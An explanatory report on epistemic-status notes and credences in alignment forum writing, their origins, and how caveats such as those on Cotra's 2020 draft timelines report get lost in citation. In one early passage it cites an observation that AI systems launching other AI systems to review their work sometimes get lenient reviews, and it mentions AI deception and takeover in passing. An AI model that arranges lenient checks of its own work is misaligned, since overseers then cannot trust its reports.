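# Epistemic-status notes and stated credences in alignment forum writing, and whether they survive citation

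## What an epistemic-status note is and where the custom came from

An epistemic status is a short statement, usually at the top of a post, of how confident the author is and on what basis. The custom is most common on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning whose members write a great deal about artificial intelligence, and on its companion site, the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum is for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Writers on both sites also attach credences to single claims, which are their degrees of belief given as probabilities. In this report, "marker" means any sign of confidence that an author attaches to a text or a claim, from an opening paragraph to an "I think" in mid-sentence. Posts from these forums end up in reading lists, news articles, academic papers and machine-written summaries, sometimes without their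 markers.

Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued against the reasons researchers give for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He put a four-sentence epistemic status at the top, ending with "So let's go!" The first sentence, "I believe I am well-versed in this subject", is his own assessment of his expertise, and he lists no degree or years of work to support it. In the second he writes that he "erred on the side of making claims that were too strong". He did this deliberately, because he preferred having readers object to precise points over trying "to edge-case every statement" by adding exceptions. The third concerns style and purpose, and defends his use of memes on the ground that safety ideas are "boring and anti-memetic".

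A reader of those four sentences knows that the author states some claims in the post more strongly than he believes them, but not which ones or by how much. One of the post's claims is that using interpretability to audit AI systems for deception is out of reach. Anyone who quotes that line alone attributes to Charbel-Raphaël a firmer opinion than he professed.

Charbel-Raphaël later supplied the missing detail himself when he reviewed the post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2023. He sorted its claims into five bands, from above 90% ("yes, I think I was correct") to below 10% ("no, I think I was basically wrong"). He put the claim that interpretability does not predict future systems well in the top band. The claim about auditing deception went in the middle one, between 30% and 70%, with the remark that "out of reach" was now "a little bit too strong". His argument that the world was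 too poorly coordinated for public interpretability research went in the bottom band. These grades include hindsight, since new techniques had appeared in the meantime, so they do not show what he believed in August 2023, but they illustrate how much confidence can vary among the claims covered by one note.

The note above *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is an opening note, which applies to the whole text. An inline marker is part of the sentence that makes the claim. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* has both a hedged title ("seem", "to me") and inline markers in the body. The author observes that when AI systems launch other AI systems to review their work, the instructions sometimes produce lenient reviews, and hedges only the suggested cause, with "I tentatively think". Writers also put markers at the end of a text. In *Tim Hua's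 Shortform*, a feed of brief posts, Hua finished some remarks on overconfident AI with "I am fairly confident in the core claims here", without using the label "epistemic status".

### What the notes report

*Epistemic status*, a 2022 explainer on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's counterpart to LessWrong, takes its definition from Urban Dictionary. Under that definition, the note tells readers how confident the author is, how much reputation the author will stake on the post, and what tests the thesis has passed. The thirteen notes that the explainer reproduces from real posts cover a wider range of things than the definition does.

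The most familiar kind of epistemic-status note states the author's confidence. One author is "Pretty confident" but also discloses bias, admitting to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". Other notes state effort, and one writer reports spending about five hours on a work test and three more editing it. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, Thomas and Eli give both, with "My best guess" and a figure of about 75 hours, and add that Thomas wrote roughly 85% of the text. Some notes describe the kind of evidence behind a post. A junior consultant explains that their experience of information security comes from one year and five projects, each with a different client, and that most security experts know more, so the note also covers expertise. Others state the post's purpose, such as getting pushback on an off-the-cuff piece, and one of the thirteen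 reads, in full, "Divine revelation."

The explainer emphasizes reasons, recommending that authors disclose their biases and qualifications, how much effort they spent, who gave feedback, and which considerations actually persuaded them, which may differ from the ones the post dwells on. For example, a post can present a table of data while its author believes the conclusion mostly from personal experience, and readers can't know that unless they are told.

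LessWrong users disagree about whether an epistemic status gives the reasons for confidence or measures it. In *Somebody explain the word epistemic to me*, an October 2024 question thread, one user held that it gives reasons, so "It's written in a textbook" would be a perfectly good status even though it leaves open how sure the speaker is. Seth Gibson disagreed and, with a wink, put his own status on the point "at 65%". The examples in *Epistemic status* partly support both views. None of the thirteen authors puts a probability on the post's thesis, and only about half express a degree of confidence in words. The "reasons" reading therefore describes practice better, though many notes plainly mix the two. The difference matters when someone cites the text, because "65%" fits into a clause, while "Five projects, each with a different client" needs its own sentence and is presumably the first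 thing an editor cuts.

### From muflax to LessWrong

The fullest account of the custom's origin is a forum comment. Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed that LessWrong add a standard field for such notes, and a user named quanticle replied that Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, took the idea from the pseudonymous essayist gwern, who took it from another pseudonymous blogger, muflax. According to quanticle, Alexander replaced gwern's fixed vocabulary with free text, and other people then began using it to be witty.

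In *Epistemic State*, muflax (2011) explains the tags on his site. The page itself is tagged "believed". He had changed his mind about some old texts and did not want to delete them, but without a label "someone might think I still endorsed them." So the earliest of these markers told readers whether the author still held a view, as well as how much he doubted it when he wrote it. According to quanticle, the tags ran from "strongly believed" through "partially believed" to "not believed", with separate ones such as "fiction" and "log" for pages that make no real claim.

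Gwern says in *About This Website* that he stole the idea from muflax. He kept "log", "fiction" and "emotional", and replaced the degrees of belief with eight fixed words: certain, highly likely, likely, possible, unlikely, highly unlikely, remote, impossible. These come from the Kesselman List of Estimative Words, a vocabulary for intelligence analysts, except that gwern uses "possible" in place of "Chances a Little Better [or Less]". In a 2017 comment on the economics site Econlib, he described the list as a standardized set that the intelligence agencies, "the CIA specifically", already have. That is probably too strong, because Kesselman proposed the list in a thesis. Gwern's definition of the tag is relevant to the later quarrel because it covers both the reasons for a view and the probability that the view is right. He says the tag conveys how strong he feels the support for an essay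 to be, "or how likely it is the overall ideas are right".

A second source, Rice's *Belief*, credits gwern for the tags on Rice's site and says that gwern got them from muflax. It also quotes an older version of gwern's text, in which the "confidence" tag was still called the "belief" tag.

The claim that the custom then passed to Scott Alexander has weaker support. Neither gwern nor Rice mentions him in these passages, and quanticle gives no source for the claim. Maggie Appleton, who recommends the notes to writers in general, calls Alexander one of the earliest well-known bloggers to use them. In *Epistemic Status*, Krycho describes adding the field to his personal website and names LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and Sarah Constantin's blog as his sources. Both accounts are consistent with Alexander having popularized the custom, but neither shows where he found it. Quanticle also thought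 Alexander used the notes only as disclaimers on wildly speculative posts. That is too narrow, since the examples Appleton collected range from "total conjecture" to "pretty good, but I make no claim this is original".

By 2016 epistemic-status notes were common on LessWrong. In *Epistemic Effort*, Raemon welcomed their "critical mass of adoption" and suggested that authors report the steps they had taken to check a claim instead of how sure they felt. His example steps ranged from "Thought about it musingly" and a five-minute timer, through talking to people one respects and devising an empirical test, to a literature review and a randomized controlled trial. At the top of the post he reported five minutes of serious thought and 45 minutes of writing, but he also stated a credence, more than 80% confidence that the idea was worth trying.

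One commenter pointed out that "thought about it for 5 minutes" makes an idea look flimsy even when the writer has years of background knowledge. Another observed that five minutes from the economist Robin Hanson on an economic question may be worth more than five hours from an average undergraduate. A third thought that Raemon had merged two scales, since a person can spend enormous effort on a speculative idea and never test it, and proposed a "Falsifiability Status" that would rate how hard the idea is to check. Raemon conceded some of this and revised the ladder to reach empirical tests sooner. He still preferred a record of steps to a bare "I'm pretty confident in this", which reads the same whoever writes it. Some authors now use both, as Thomas and Eli did.

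### What writers gain

Zuegel (2018), in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, says she began using the notes "as a hack in order to publish half-baked ideas", so she found it hilarious when readers praised them. Some years earlier she had written an essay arguing that totalitarian government may make sense at a very small scale, with Singapore as the example. She didn't publish it, because she could argue the opposite case just as well and her intuition favored that case. When a friend asked about the essay, she noticed that she was happy to explain the idea in conversation, where she could say how little she trusted it, and that she could do the same on her blog.

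She does think the practice is honest, and she lists other benefits she discovered later. Authors can publish a rough piece labelled as rough, and explore an odd idea without staking their identity on it. Readers who can follow the steps to a conclusion are more likely to find the step they dispute. Rice makes the same argument more abstractly, saying that publishing something also implies that one believes it strongly enough to publish it, and that a tag such as "unlikely" cancels most of that implication.

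Epistemic-status notes can also improve a post's style. One commenter under Raemon's 2018 proposal remarked that an epistemic status lets an author leave out most of the qualifiers they would otherwise be tempted to scatter through the post. Raemon recalled a post by Sarah Constantin that sounded surer than she was. When readers complained, she answered that she found it harder to think while adjusting her words to seem modest enough. Raemon wanted a way to "separate out the expression of confidence from the writing". One of the thirteen notes in *Epistemic status* reads, "I removed most weasel words for clarity, but that doesn't mean I'm very confident." Gwern has since made this a rule. In his *Style Guide* for 2026, he asks for prose that is "analytic, declarative, and unhedged" and reserves Kesselman's words for probabilities.

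Moving hedges into an opening note makes citation risky, because the cleaner sentences that follow all depend on a note that a quotation will normally leave out. Sentences with inline hedges are safe to quote one at a time. The explainer gives a related warning that readers of the original post often accept a conclusion too readily, even when a note above it describes the thoughts as rough. It advises authors who are very unsure to repeat their uncertainty in the body, clearly and more than once. This advice is sound, though following it gives up some of the stylistic gain.

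### Credences and calibration

Words for confidence mean different things to different people. *Creating a Text Shorthand for Uncertainty* notes that "very certain" may mean 80% to the writer and 95% to the reader. In the thread *Somebody explain the word epistemic to me*, Gibson gave the standard example, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave President Kennedy's planned invasion of Cuba a "fair chance". Kennedy went ahead and learned only later that the phrase had meant one chance in three. Numbers remove this ambiguity, so many alignment writers use them for the claims they care about most.

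Unlike a word such as "probably", a credence can also be tested for calibration. A person is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims they give 70% prove true. If a writer gives 70% to each of twenty separate claims, fourteen successes would be a perfect match. Ten would suggest overconfidence and nineteen underconfidence, but twelve or sixteen would mean little, because chance alone often produces a deviation that large with only twenty claims. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since someone who gives 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but can't predict the next toss.

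None of this helps much with a single claim. If a claim given 70% turns out false, that doesn't prove the credence was wrong, since three in ten such claims should fail. Many credences in alignment writing concern events that can happen only once, such as a takeover by AI systems, and there is no track record of similar events to score them against. The reader has only the number and the exact wording of the claim, including any date or condition, so changing the wording can mislead the reader as much as changing the number.

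### Kept, altered, dropped

A later author who repeats a marked claim keeps the marker by preserving its meaning, in whatever words, alters it by changing its meaning, and drops it by leaving it out. Three imaginary citations of Charbel-Raphaël's post show the difference. "Charbel-Raphaël, who admits to overstating his claims in order to provoke discussion, holds that auditing deception with interpretability is out of reach" keeps the marker. "Charbel-Raphaël, an expert who is certain of his case, holds that auditing deception with interpretability is out of reach" alters it, because he said only that he believed himself well-versed and expressly disclaimed certainty. "Auditing deception with interpretability is out of reach", followed only by his name and the year, drops it.

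Writers can alter a confidence marker without meaning to. Appleton says gwern gives each post a numerical "certainty" rating, but gwern says his confidence tag is a word and the numbers on his pages rate how important the topic is. Omitting a marker is not always a fault either, because someone who wants to refute an argument may not need to know how strongly its author believed it.

Repeating a claim without its epistemic status does harm when later readers treat the claim as testimony. *Epistemic status* illustrates this with three people, A, B and C. C sees that A and B both believe something and adopts the belief, and A and B then become more confident because C agrees. But B believed it only because A did, so the whole group is relying on A. If A had called the idea a rough guess and B left that out when repeating it, C had no chance to discount it.

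How often each outcome occurs is unknown, because no one seems to have taken a representative sample of marked posts and followed them through the texts that cite them. The evidence comes from a few prominent cases, among them Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, and the scenario *AI 2027*. These cases are useful because the marked original and the later versions are both public and can be compared. Their fame may bias the evidence in either direction, since a famous forecast attracts careful readers who know its caveats, but also reporters and summarizers who need one number quickly.

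## LessWrong's 2018 proposal for a standard status field

In August 2018 Raemon, one of the people who run LessWrong, proposed adding an epistemic status field to the form for publishing a post. He wanted the site to deserve a reputation for sound reasoning, but he also thought people need a looser, more playful setting to try out new ideas. With an official label, readers would know which kind of post they had opened.

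Under the proposal, authors would have had a box for free text and a menu with four options. "Empty" was for older posts and anything that didn't fit the scheme. "Exploratory" was for brainstorming, "My Best Guess" for ideas the author was pretty sure of and wanted tested, and "Authoritative" for strong claims backed by evidence that others could inspect. The labels were partly instructions to critics, who were to treat an exploratory post playfully and save serious criticism for a best guess. Raemon labelled the proposal "My best guess" and added that he had talked to two or three people about it.

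A user named ESRogs asked Raemon whether he had tried the labels on a sample of existing posts. Raemon hadn't, and he could already think of a gap, since an author who has thought about something only a little may not want to call the result a best guess. He had avoided a finer scale because he feared that more options would paralyze authors.

### A fixed list or free text

Most of the debate concerned the free-text box. Quanticle, who in the same thread traced the custom back to muflax, would support the field only if authors had to choose from a fixed list, so that readers could compare posts and software could filter them. Quanticle ignored most free-text notes because authors used them to show off their wit, and later added that a friend ran a Tumblr blog of joke statuses. Raemon had noticed more of these jokes over the previous year, but still thought that a single list would lose too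 much, because a remark such as "political, controversial and opinionated" tells readers something useful about an exploratory post. The two came close to agreement when Quanticle offered to accept about 140 characters of explanation from authors who had first picked a label. Another developer, habryka, said that this was roughly the plan.

Vladimir Nesov objected to both a fixed list and a free-text field. He said a fixed list loses nuance, and compared it to a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong and you have to endorse one. He thought a free-text field would only remind authors to write a note, which the site could do without adding a field. Quanticle answered that losing nuance hurts the writer but helps the reader. Raemon then suggested making the menu and the text box independently optional. This addressed Nesov's complaint but reduced the benefit to readers,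 since a filter can't sort posts that have no label.

Adam Zerner defended free text, arguing that readers can infer a good deal from it. He thought "Casual" suggests that the author did little research, and that an author who was especially sure or doubtful would probably have said so. Said Achmiz replied that such inferences depend on shared background, which he often lacked despite having read the site's authors since before LessWrong existed. He thought notes that only insiders can understand suited a closed community but not public debate. A later comment under Raemon's proposal supports Achmiz. A user named Slider had met the notes in random posts, couldn't tell how to take them, and felt unable to participate.

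Achmiz's objection matters most for citation. Reporters, policy analysts and academics from other fields are outsiders in his sense, and they can't preserve the meaning of a note they don't understand. A fixed list would have helped them, provided they could find the definitions.

Gordon Seidoh Worley disliked the idea and found it weird to put a status at the head of a post. He advised authors to write better and express their confidence in the body instead. Sarah Constantin's trouble with modest wording had partly prompted the proposal, but Worley found that searching for words that matched his confidence helped him work out what he meant. His method also keeps the hedge in the sentence when someone quotes it, an advantage neither side mentioned.

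The thread also raised two practical problems. A user named Pattern listed other uses of the notes, including legal disclaimers, instructions on who should skip the post, and updates, such as that a prediction had failed. Four labels couldn't cover all of these. Raemon pointed out that several prominent authors, including Scott Alexander, published mainly on their own sites, which wouldn't have the field. They would have had to add the label by hand to the LessWrong copy.

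LessWrong does not appear to have built the field. Authors still type their notes as ordinary text, as Charbel-Raphaël did in 2023. The site's March 2026 announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, describes hidden settings panels, automatic saving, interactive widgets and blocks for machine-written text, but no status field. At least three later posts on alignment link to the 2018 proposal, including Thomas and Eli's survey of that research.

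### How a claim loses its note

When authors state their confidence in a note instead of in the prose, as Raemon wanted, a later writer can copy the claim without the confidence. Suppose a post titled "AI companies will stop publishing safety research" has the note "Epistemic status: speculative, about 30%" at the top, and its body begins with a flat prediction. A writer who quotes only that prediction leaves out the 30%. If the post instead gave the 30% in its first sentence, anyone who quoted the whole sentence would include it.

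| What reaches the reader | 30% in an opening note | 30% inside the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI companies will stop publishing safety research | The same |
| Link preview | The title, the note and the start of the body | The title and the start of the body, including the 30% |
| Quoted sentence | "By 2030 the largest AI companies will have stopped publishing their safety research." | "There is about a 30% chance that by 2030 the largest AI companies will have stopped publishing their safety research." |
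| Plausible one-line summary | The author argues that AI companies will stop publishing safety research by 2030. | The author sees a 30% chance that AI companies will stop publishing safety research by 2030. |

The quoted sentence in the first version is the most misleading. An author who gives an event 30% thinks it probably won't happen, but the quotation presents it as their prediction. The one-line summary makes the same error, although it describes the body of the post accurately. A careful summarizer would include the note, but only after recognizing it as part of the argument rather than front matter.

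Putting the number inside the claim leaves the title unchanged, so the title needs its own label. A quoter can also drop the 30% by starting after "that", which still leaves a complete sentence. "I put about 30% on the largest AI companies having stopped publishing their safety research by 2030" is harder to trim, because the words after "30% on" aren't a complete sentence. Someone summarizing the claim might also replace the number with "may", which would fit 5% or 60% equally well.

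Readers also can't tell which claims the 30% covers, as with Charbel-Raphaël's opening note. Suppose the prediction in the invented post holds only if the research is commercially valuable, competitors can use it, and no law or agreement obliges companies to publish. If these three conditions are independent and the author gives each 67%, the prediction gets 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 30%. A careful writer who quotes only the step about competitors and adds "the author puts this at 30%" would then be reporting less than half of the author's actual confidence in that step, even though the number is copied correctly. With a separate credence on each step, this mistake would be hard to make.

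Link previews are the only route in the example that works well for an opening note. According to *New Feature Link Previews*, LessWrong's announcement of the feature, a reader who hovers over a link to a post sees its title, its first couple of paragraphs and some other details. LessWrong may have changed the length since, but any preview that starts at the top of the post will include a note placed there. It will not show the 30% if that figure is part of a claim in the tenth paragraph. The preview of a comment shows the comment and the title of the post above it, so a link to a comment on the invented post would show the flat title without the note.

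Some authors resent the space that epistemic-status notes take up in post previews. In the 2018 thread, Chris_Leong complained that a note used up "valuable preview real estate" that could have persuaded people to read on. He had started putting his notes after the first paragraph, where a preview of a couple of paragraphs should still include them. Raemon's field could have met the complaint if the site had displayed the label beside the title, where people who read only the title would also have seen it, at least on LessWrong.

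Previews that don't start at the top of a post are more likely to omit its note. *Beta-Beta Testing* describes an earlier trial of a new front page, on which clicking a post opened an extract that the site cut off after 450 pixels. The developers planned to let authors choose their own extracts of up to 500 words. They modeled this on Facebook, where people who share a long essay often pick its most interesting passage, wherever it appears. An author who picked such a passage from the invented post would themselves be leaving out the 30%.

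### Putting the number next to the claim

In the 2018 thread, Raemon also mentioned a separate feature for probabilities, called "claims", that LessWrong's developers had been planning. Authors would attach a probability to a particular statement, and other users could add their own, as on the website Arbital. Raemon thought explicit confidence belonged there and not in the status field. Quanticle liked this idea much better, because PredictionBook, a site for recording forecasts, had no room for the reasoning behind them.

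In *Embedded Interactive Predictions on LessWrong*, the site and the research organization Ought announced a similar feature that let authors place yes-or-no questions inside posts and comments. Readers could hover over a question to see other people's predictions and click to add their own. *Forum Update New Features December 2020* announced the same embedded questions for the EA Forum. LessWrong later added reactions that let readers mark how likely they find a claim, though these record the reader's confidence and not the author's.

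An embedded question on LessWrong ties a probability to exact wording, but that link can be lost when the post is copied elsewhere. In the *2025 Prediction Thread*, the developer jimrandomh explained that a post's HTML contains only an identifying code and the word "Prediction" where the question appears, so a program has to send a separate query to find out who predicted what. An archive or text-collection tool that copied only the HTML would get neither the claim nor any number, though it would keep a "30%" written in an ordinary sentence.

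Readers can also misjudge how much text a label covers. A user commenting on Raemon's proposal asked whether LessWrong should add a "Machine-Generated" status. The March 2026 announcement introduced a similar label for single passages, requiring authors to put text that a language model wrote or substantially edited in a marked block headed by the model's name. When a commenter suggested a single tag showing how much the author of a post had relied on a model, a defender of the policy answered that labelling a post "50% AI written" would hardly help, because readers need to know which sentences report what a person actually thought or felt. The same argument counts against giving one confidence level for a post with many claims. Even with marked blocks, one reader at first thought that the label covered only the paragraph bearing the model's name, and a moderator wanted the blocks to look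 more like quotations so that people skimming wouldn't mistake them for the main text.

A compromise for stating confidence is to give each part of a post its own note, as *Epistemic status* recommends for longer posts with different claims. This makes clearer what each note covers, but quoting a sentence on its own still separates it from its note.

A blogger called niplav went further in *Subscripts for Probabilities* and proposed printing the credence as a subscript directly after the statement, possibly with a link to the same question on a forecasting site. The aim was to make credences easy to use in everyday prose. "I assign 35% to North Korea testing an intercontinental ballistic missile" by the end of the year is clumsy, and niplav thought that putting the number after an ordinary sentence would remove most of the clumsiness. Niplav also considered adding the hours of thought behind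 a number, as in "55%:20h", but found this too cumbersome.

Niplav's rule for negation is that the number applies to the literal meaning of the whole preceding sentence, including every "not". A sentence with several claims needs small brackets around each. One of niplav's examples is "I don't think ⸤your uncle is going to be happy about that⸥", followed by 15%. The brackets limit the 15% to the uncle being happy, so he will probably be unhappy. Quoting the sentence without the brackets reverses the forecast, because the 15% then applies to his not being happy, which implies an 85% chance that he will be.

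Commenters were more worried about software. Searches can miss special subscript characters, and some tools remove or garble them. Niplav admitted being unable to search for the probabilities in the post itself. At least one plain-text copy of the discussion has lost some of its numbers. One commenter's preferred form put a subscript 55% after "I think", but the sentence in that copy reads only "I think it'll rain tomorrow". Another commenter preferred to state the probability in ordinary text, which needs no explanation and avoids these problems. That is safer for a claim that other people will quote, even if it reads less smoothly.

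### The 2026 norms paper

Formal research has its own proposals for tying confidence to claims. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes eight principles for alignment researchers and a rubric for scoring papers from 0 to 2 on each. Navaie discusses LessWrong essays but not epistemic-status notes, though several of the requirements are similar to them. The third principle requires authors to match the strength of every claim to quantified support, such as an interval or a formal proof. The requirements for exploratory work are lighter, mainly to label conjectures clearly, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a list of uncertainties.

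In an appendix, Navaie asks for an explicit uncertainty range next to any headline effect size, meaning the measured strength of a paper's main result. This is the paper's closest requirement to an inline credence. If a training method reduced deceptive answers by 40%, the author would give the range, perhaps 25% to 55%, beside that figure. Navaie also wants each result to carry a blunt statement of the conditions under which it holds. These rules put the qualification beside the result, so a reader who copies the headline number can see the range.

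The rule about labelling conjectures is less secure. In the list of obligations, the eighth principle is "Epistemic Hygiene", which includes "clear labelling of conjecture". In the scoring rubric, the eighth principle is "Decision relevance", which concerns what a result does and doesn't imply for decision-makers. The rubric has no separate criterion for labelling conjectures, so a paper could apparently earn full marks without labelling any.

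In Navaie's pilot of ten alignment papers, nine had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk. Navaie coded them alone, and the 95% interval is about 60% to 98%. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, every group of papers scored zero for uncertainty accounting, which calls for a structured list of assumptions and unknowns. Navaie considers the findings consistent because papers admit limits in prose but rarely in structured form. That doesn't fully explain the zeros, since the rubric awards one point for an unstructured discussion of uncertainty. The difference may come from the samples, which are very small and contain different papers.

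Like an opening note, a limitations section is separate from the headline result, so a quotation can leave it out. The code does little to prevent this because its duties apply to the researchers who make a claim. None of its eight principles requires later authors who cite the claim to repeat its range or label.

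## Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), asked LessWrong users for comments on her long forecast of when AI would transform the world. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of work on AI risk, so readers had reason to wonder whether the forecast was also the funder's. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post linking to the report, Cotra (2020) wrote that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

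Most of Cotra's post works as an epistemic-status note, though she didn't label it one. She had concentrated on the "high-level structure of the framework", so the numerical estimates were "very much in flux". She had written most of the report before July and had not yet worked in all the feedback she had received since, and she warned that "there may well be some errors". She therefore asked people not to share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter.

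This request goes further than an ordinary epistemic status because it concerns how readers share the text. Cotra couldn't enforce it, since anyone could open the report in a Google Drive folder. Her note contains no forecast. The dates are in the report, which has a similar disclaimer, so a later writer could copy a date without the note.

### What the report estimated

Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", which she defined as software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. To make this measurable, she required it to speed up world economic growth tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, which would more than double the economy within four years. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Cotra said she had deliberately left open what the software would be like, so that people wouldn't get stuck on whether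 it had to be a single program or have feelings. She thought a system could meet the definition while being somewhat less capable overall than a human.

Cotra's method starts with the human brain, which by her central estimate does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. She then uses six "biological anchors", which are guesses at the computation needed to train a transformative model. The lowest is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which over thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, comes to 10^24 operations. The highest is everything our ancestors' nervous systems computed over more than a billion years of evolution. Three anchors between these assume a neural network about ten times the size of the brain, trained much as developers train models today. They run from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on how long the model has to act before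 it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. The last anchor starts from the amount of information in the human genome.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight and assumed that better algorithms would reduce the computation required over time. She compared the result with the computation that a well-funded project could buy as chips became cheaper and budgets grew. She used the first year in which a project could afford the training run as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, and her median was about 2050.

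Her answers to Filan show that the note's caution was justified. The estimates of the computation needed for training spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She called weighting the anchors "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise" and said she had "basically nothing to go on" for the limits on algorithmic progress. If she assumed that developers would already spend $100 billion on a training run instead of $1 billion, the probability of transformative AI within five years rose from 3% to 10%. She trusted the median more than the rest of the distribution, but thought people should still be very uncertain after reading the report.

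### Copies, summaries and citations

The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that uses text-to-speech software to read out forum posts, made an episode of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* that includes the entire note. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography also reproduces the note in full, as the post's abstract. Both copies include the warning that the estimates are in flux, but neither includes the median.

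The same bibliography also lists the report separately, but without Cotra's caveats. A language model wrote the abstract for the first part of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). That abstract gives a median of 2052 and a range from 2036 to 2100, but omits the draft status and the disclaimer. The abstract for the fourth part changes the definition of transformative AI to a system that matches or exceeds human performance on a wide range of important tasks and so causes major social and economic change, leaving out the tenfold acceleration.

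Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual summary from a research group that studies trends in AI, introduces the work as "Ajeya Cotra's draft report". The summary consists largely of diagrams, and Cotra had asked people not to circulate key graphics on their own. But readers can click some of the boxes to open the matching part of the report, and Cotra gave detailed feedback on the summary. A diagram of this kind is fairly "high-bandwidth" and is consistent with the reason for her request.

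Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario project *AI 2027*, praised the framework in a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*. He wrote that everyone's timelines should come from variations on Cotra's model, but he thought her estimate of the required computation was too high. He later recalled that his own inputs gave a median of about 2030. Kokotajlo didn't repeat Cotra's warnings, but he used the report as she had suggested, taking the structure seriously and treating the numbers as provisional.

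Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, brought the report to a wider audience in 2021 with *Forecasting Transformative AI* on his blog Cold Takes. He introduced it by its title, without the word "draft", as the forecast he found "most informative" for transformative AI, "with some caveats". He also told readers that he had changed the definition. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", and focused on systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. His definition is based on what AI can do, while Cotra's is based on economic growth. AI could meet one definition years before the other if, for example, companies and governments were slow to adopt the new systems.

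Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, attacked the report in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Much of the piece is an invented dialogue in which a character called OpenPhil says it has commissioned a report on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and that its leadership takes the report very seriously. The character's speech links to the report as a "full draft", so the draft status survived. But Yudkowsky attributed the forecast to OpenPhil, although Cotra had said it didn't represent the institution's view. He also replaced transformative AI with AGI, which usually means AI that can do whatever a human can. Readers can tell that the character is satirical, but its speech doesn't mention Cotra's disclaimer.

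Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in 2022 in *Biological Anchors*. He noted that Open Philanthropy called the document informal, then joked that 169 pages likely to affect millions of dollars in funding sounded fairly formal. This is a good way to handle a marker one doubts, because readers learn both what it was and why the reviewer discounts it. Alexander described the question as when human-level AI would arrive, but used Cotra's term when giving her results, including a 50% chance by 2052. The report persuaded him only mildly, and he wrote that he did "not make an update of literally zero".

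Academic citations mostly dropped the report's warnings. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's whose own draft had the same disclaimer, cited her model as giving a more than 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070. He put "transformative AI" in quotation marks, linked to its definition, and attributed the number to "Cotra's model" rather than to Open Philanthropy. However, he introduced her work as part of a set of Open Philanthropy investigations and mentioned neither its draft status nor its disclaimer.

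*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, calls the framework the "most mechanistically rigorous approach" to the question and says Cotra developed it "for Open Philanthropy". She did work there, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the forecast was the organization's. The passage doesn't call the 2020 report a draft. It warns that modest changes to the inputs can move the forecast by decades, but presents this as the survey's own criticism of the method. A reader wouldn't know that Cotra had given a similar warning when she released the report, describing her estimates as "in flux".

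### Whether it was Open Philanthropy's view

In December 2025 the disclaimer became the subject of a dispute. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) said he had been criticizing the funder in private and wanted insiders to correct him if he was wrong. He believed that Open Philanthropy's position as late as 2020 had centered on Cotra's estimate, which he summarized as a median of 30 years to AGI, and that such beliefs had controlled its grants. He expected people to object that this "wasn't an official OpenPhil view", and argued that an organization can tolerate dissenting opinions without letting them influence its decisions. He also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were representative of the funder's view.

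Yudkowsky blamed Open Philanthropy more than he blamed Cotra, because he thought an organization that sponsors and cites a piece of work is answerable for it. He added in the discussion that he would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the estimate "Obviously wrong but maybe somebody builds on it someday". Cotra's note warned only of possible errors and unfinished inputs. Repeating it faithfully wouldn't have satisfied Yudkowsky, who thought the whole approach was invalid.

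Several replies described more varied opinions inside Open Philanthropy. According to one commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, many staff had medians under 30 years, and most of the funding for AI safety targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. The commenter cited a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky wrote that a probability above 10% of AGI before 2036 was important to how highly he prioritized the cause. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, had the impression that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. These are recollections, and nobody produced a survey of staff opinion from 2020.

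Yudkowsky got some support from a researcher who had worked at a center funded by Open Philanthropy. The researcher wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that, if one had to ascribe a belief to the organization around 2020, a median of about 30 years was reasonable, though it threw away "tons of detail". But the researcher denied that Open Philanthropy had tried to promote the figure, since it had also published a report with much longer timelines and later one with much shorter ones, and no organization could hold all three views. A staff member had also refused to tell the researcher their view on some question, for fear that grantees would adapt their opinions to the funder's.

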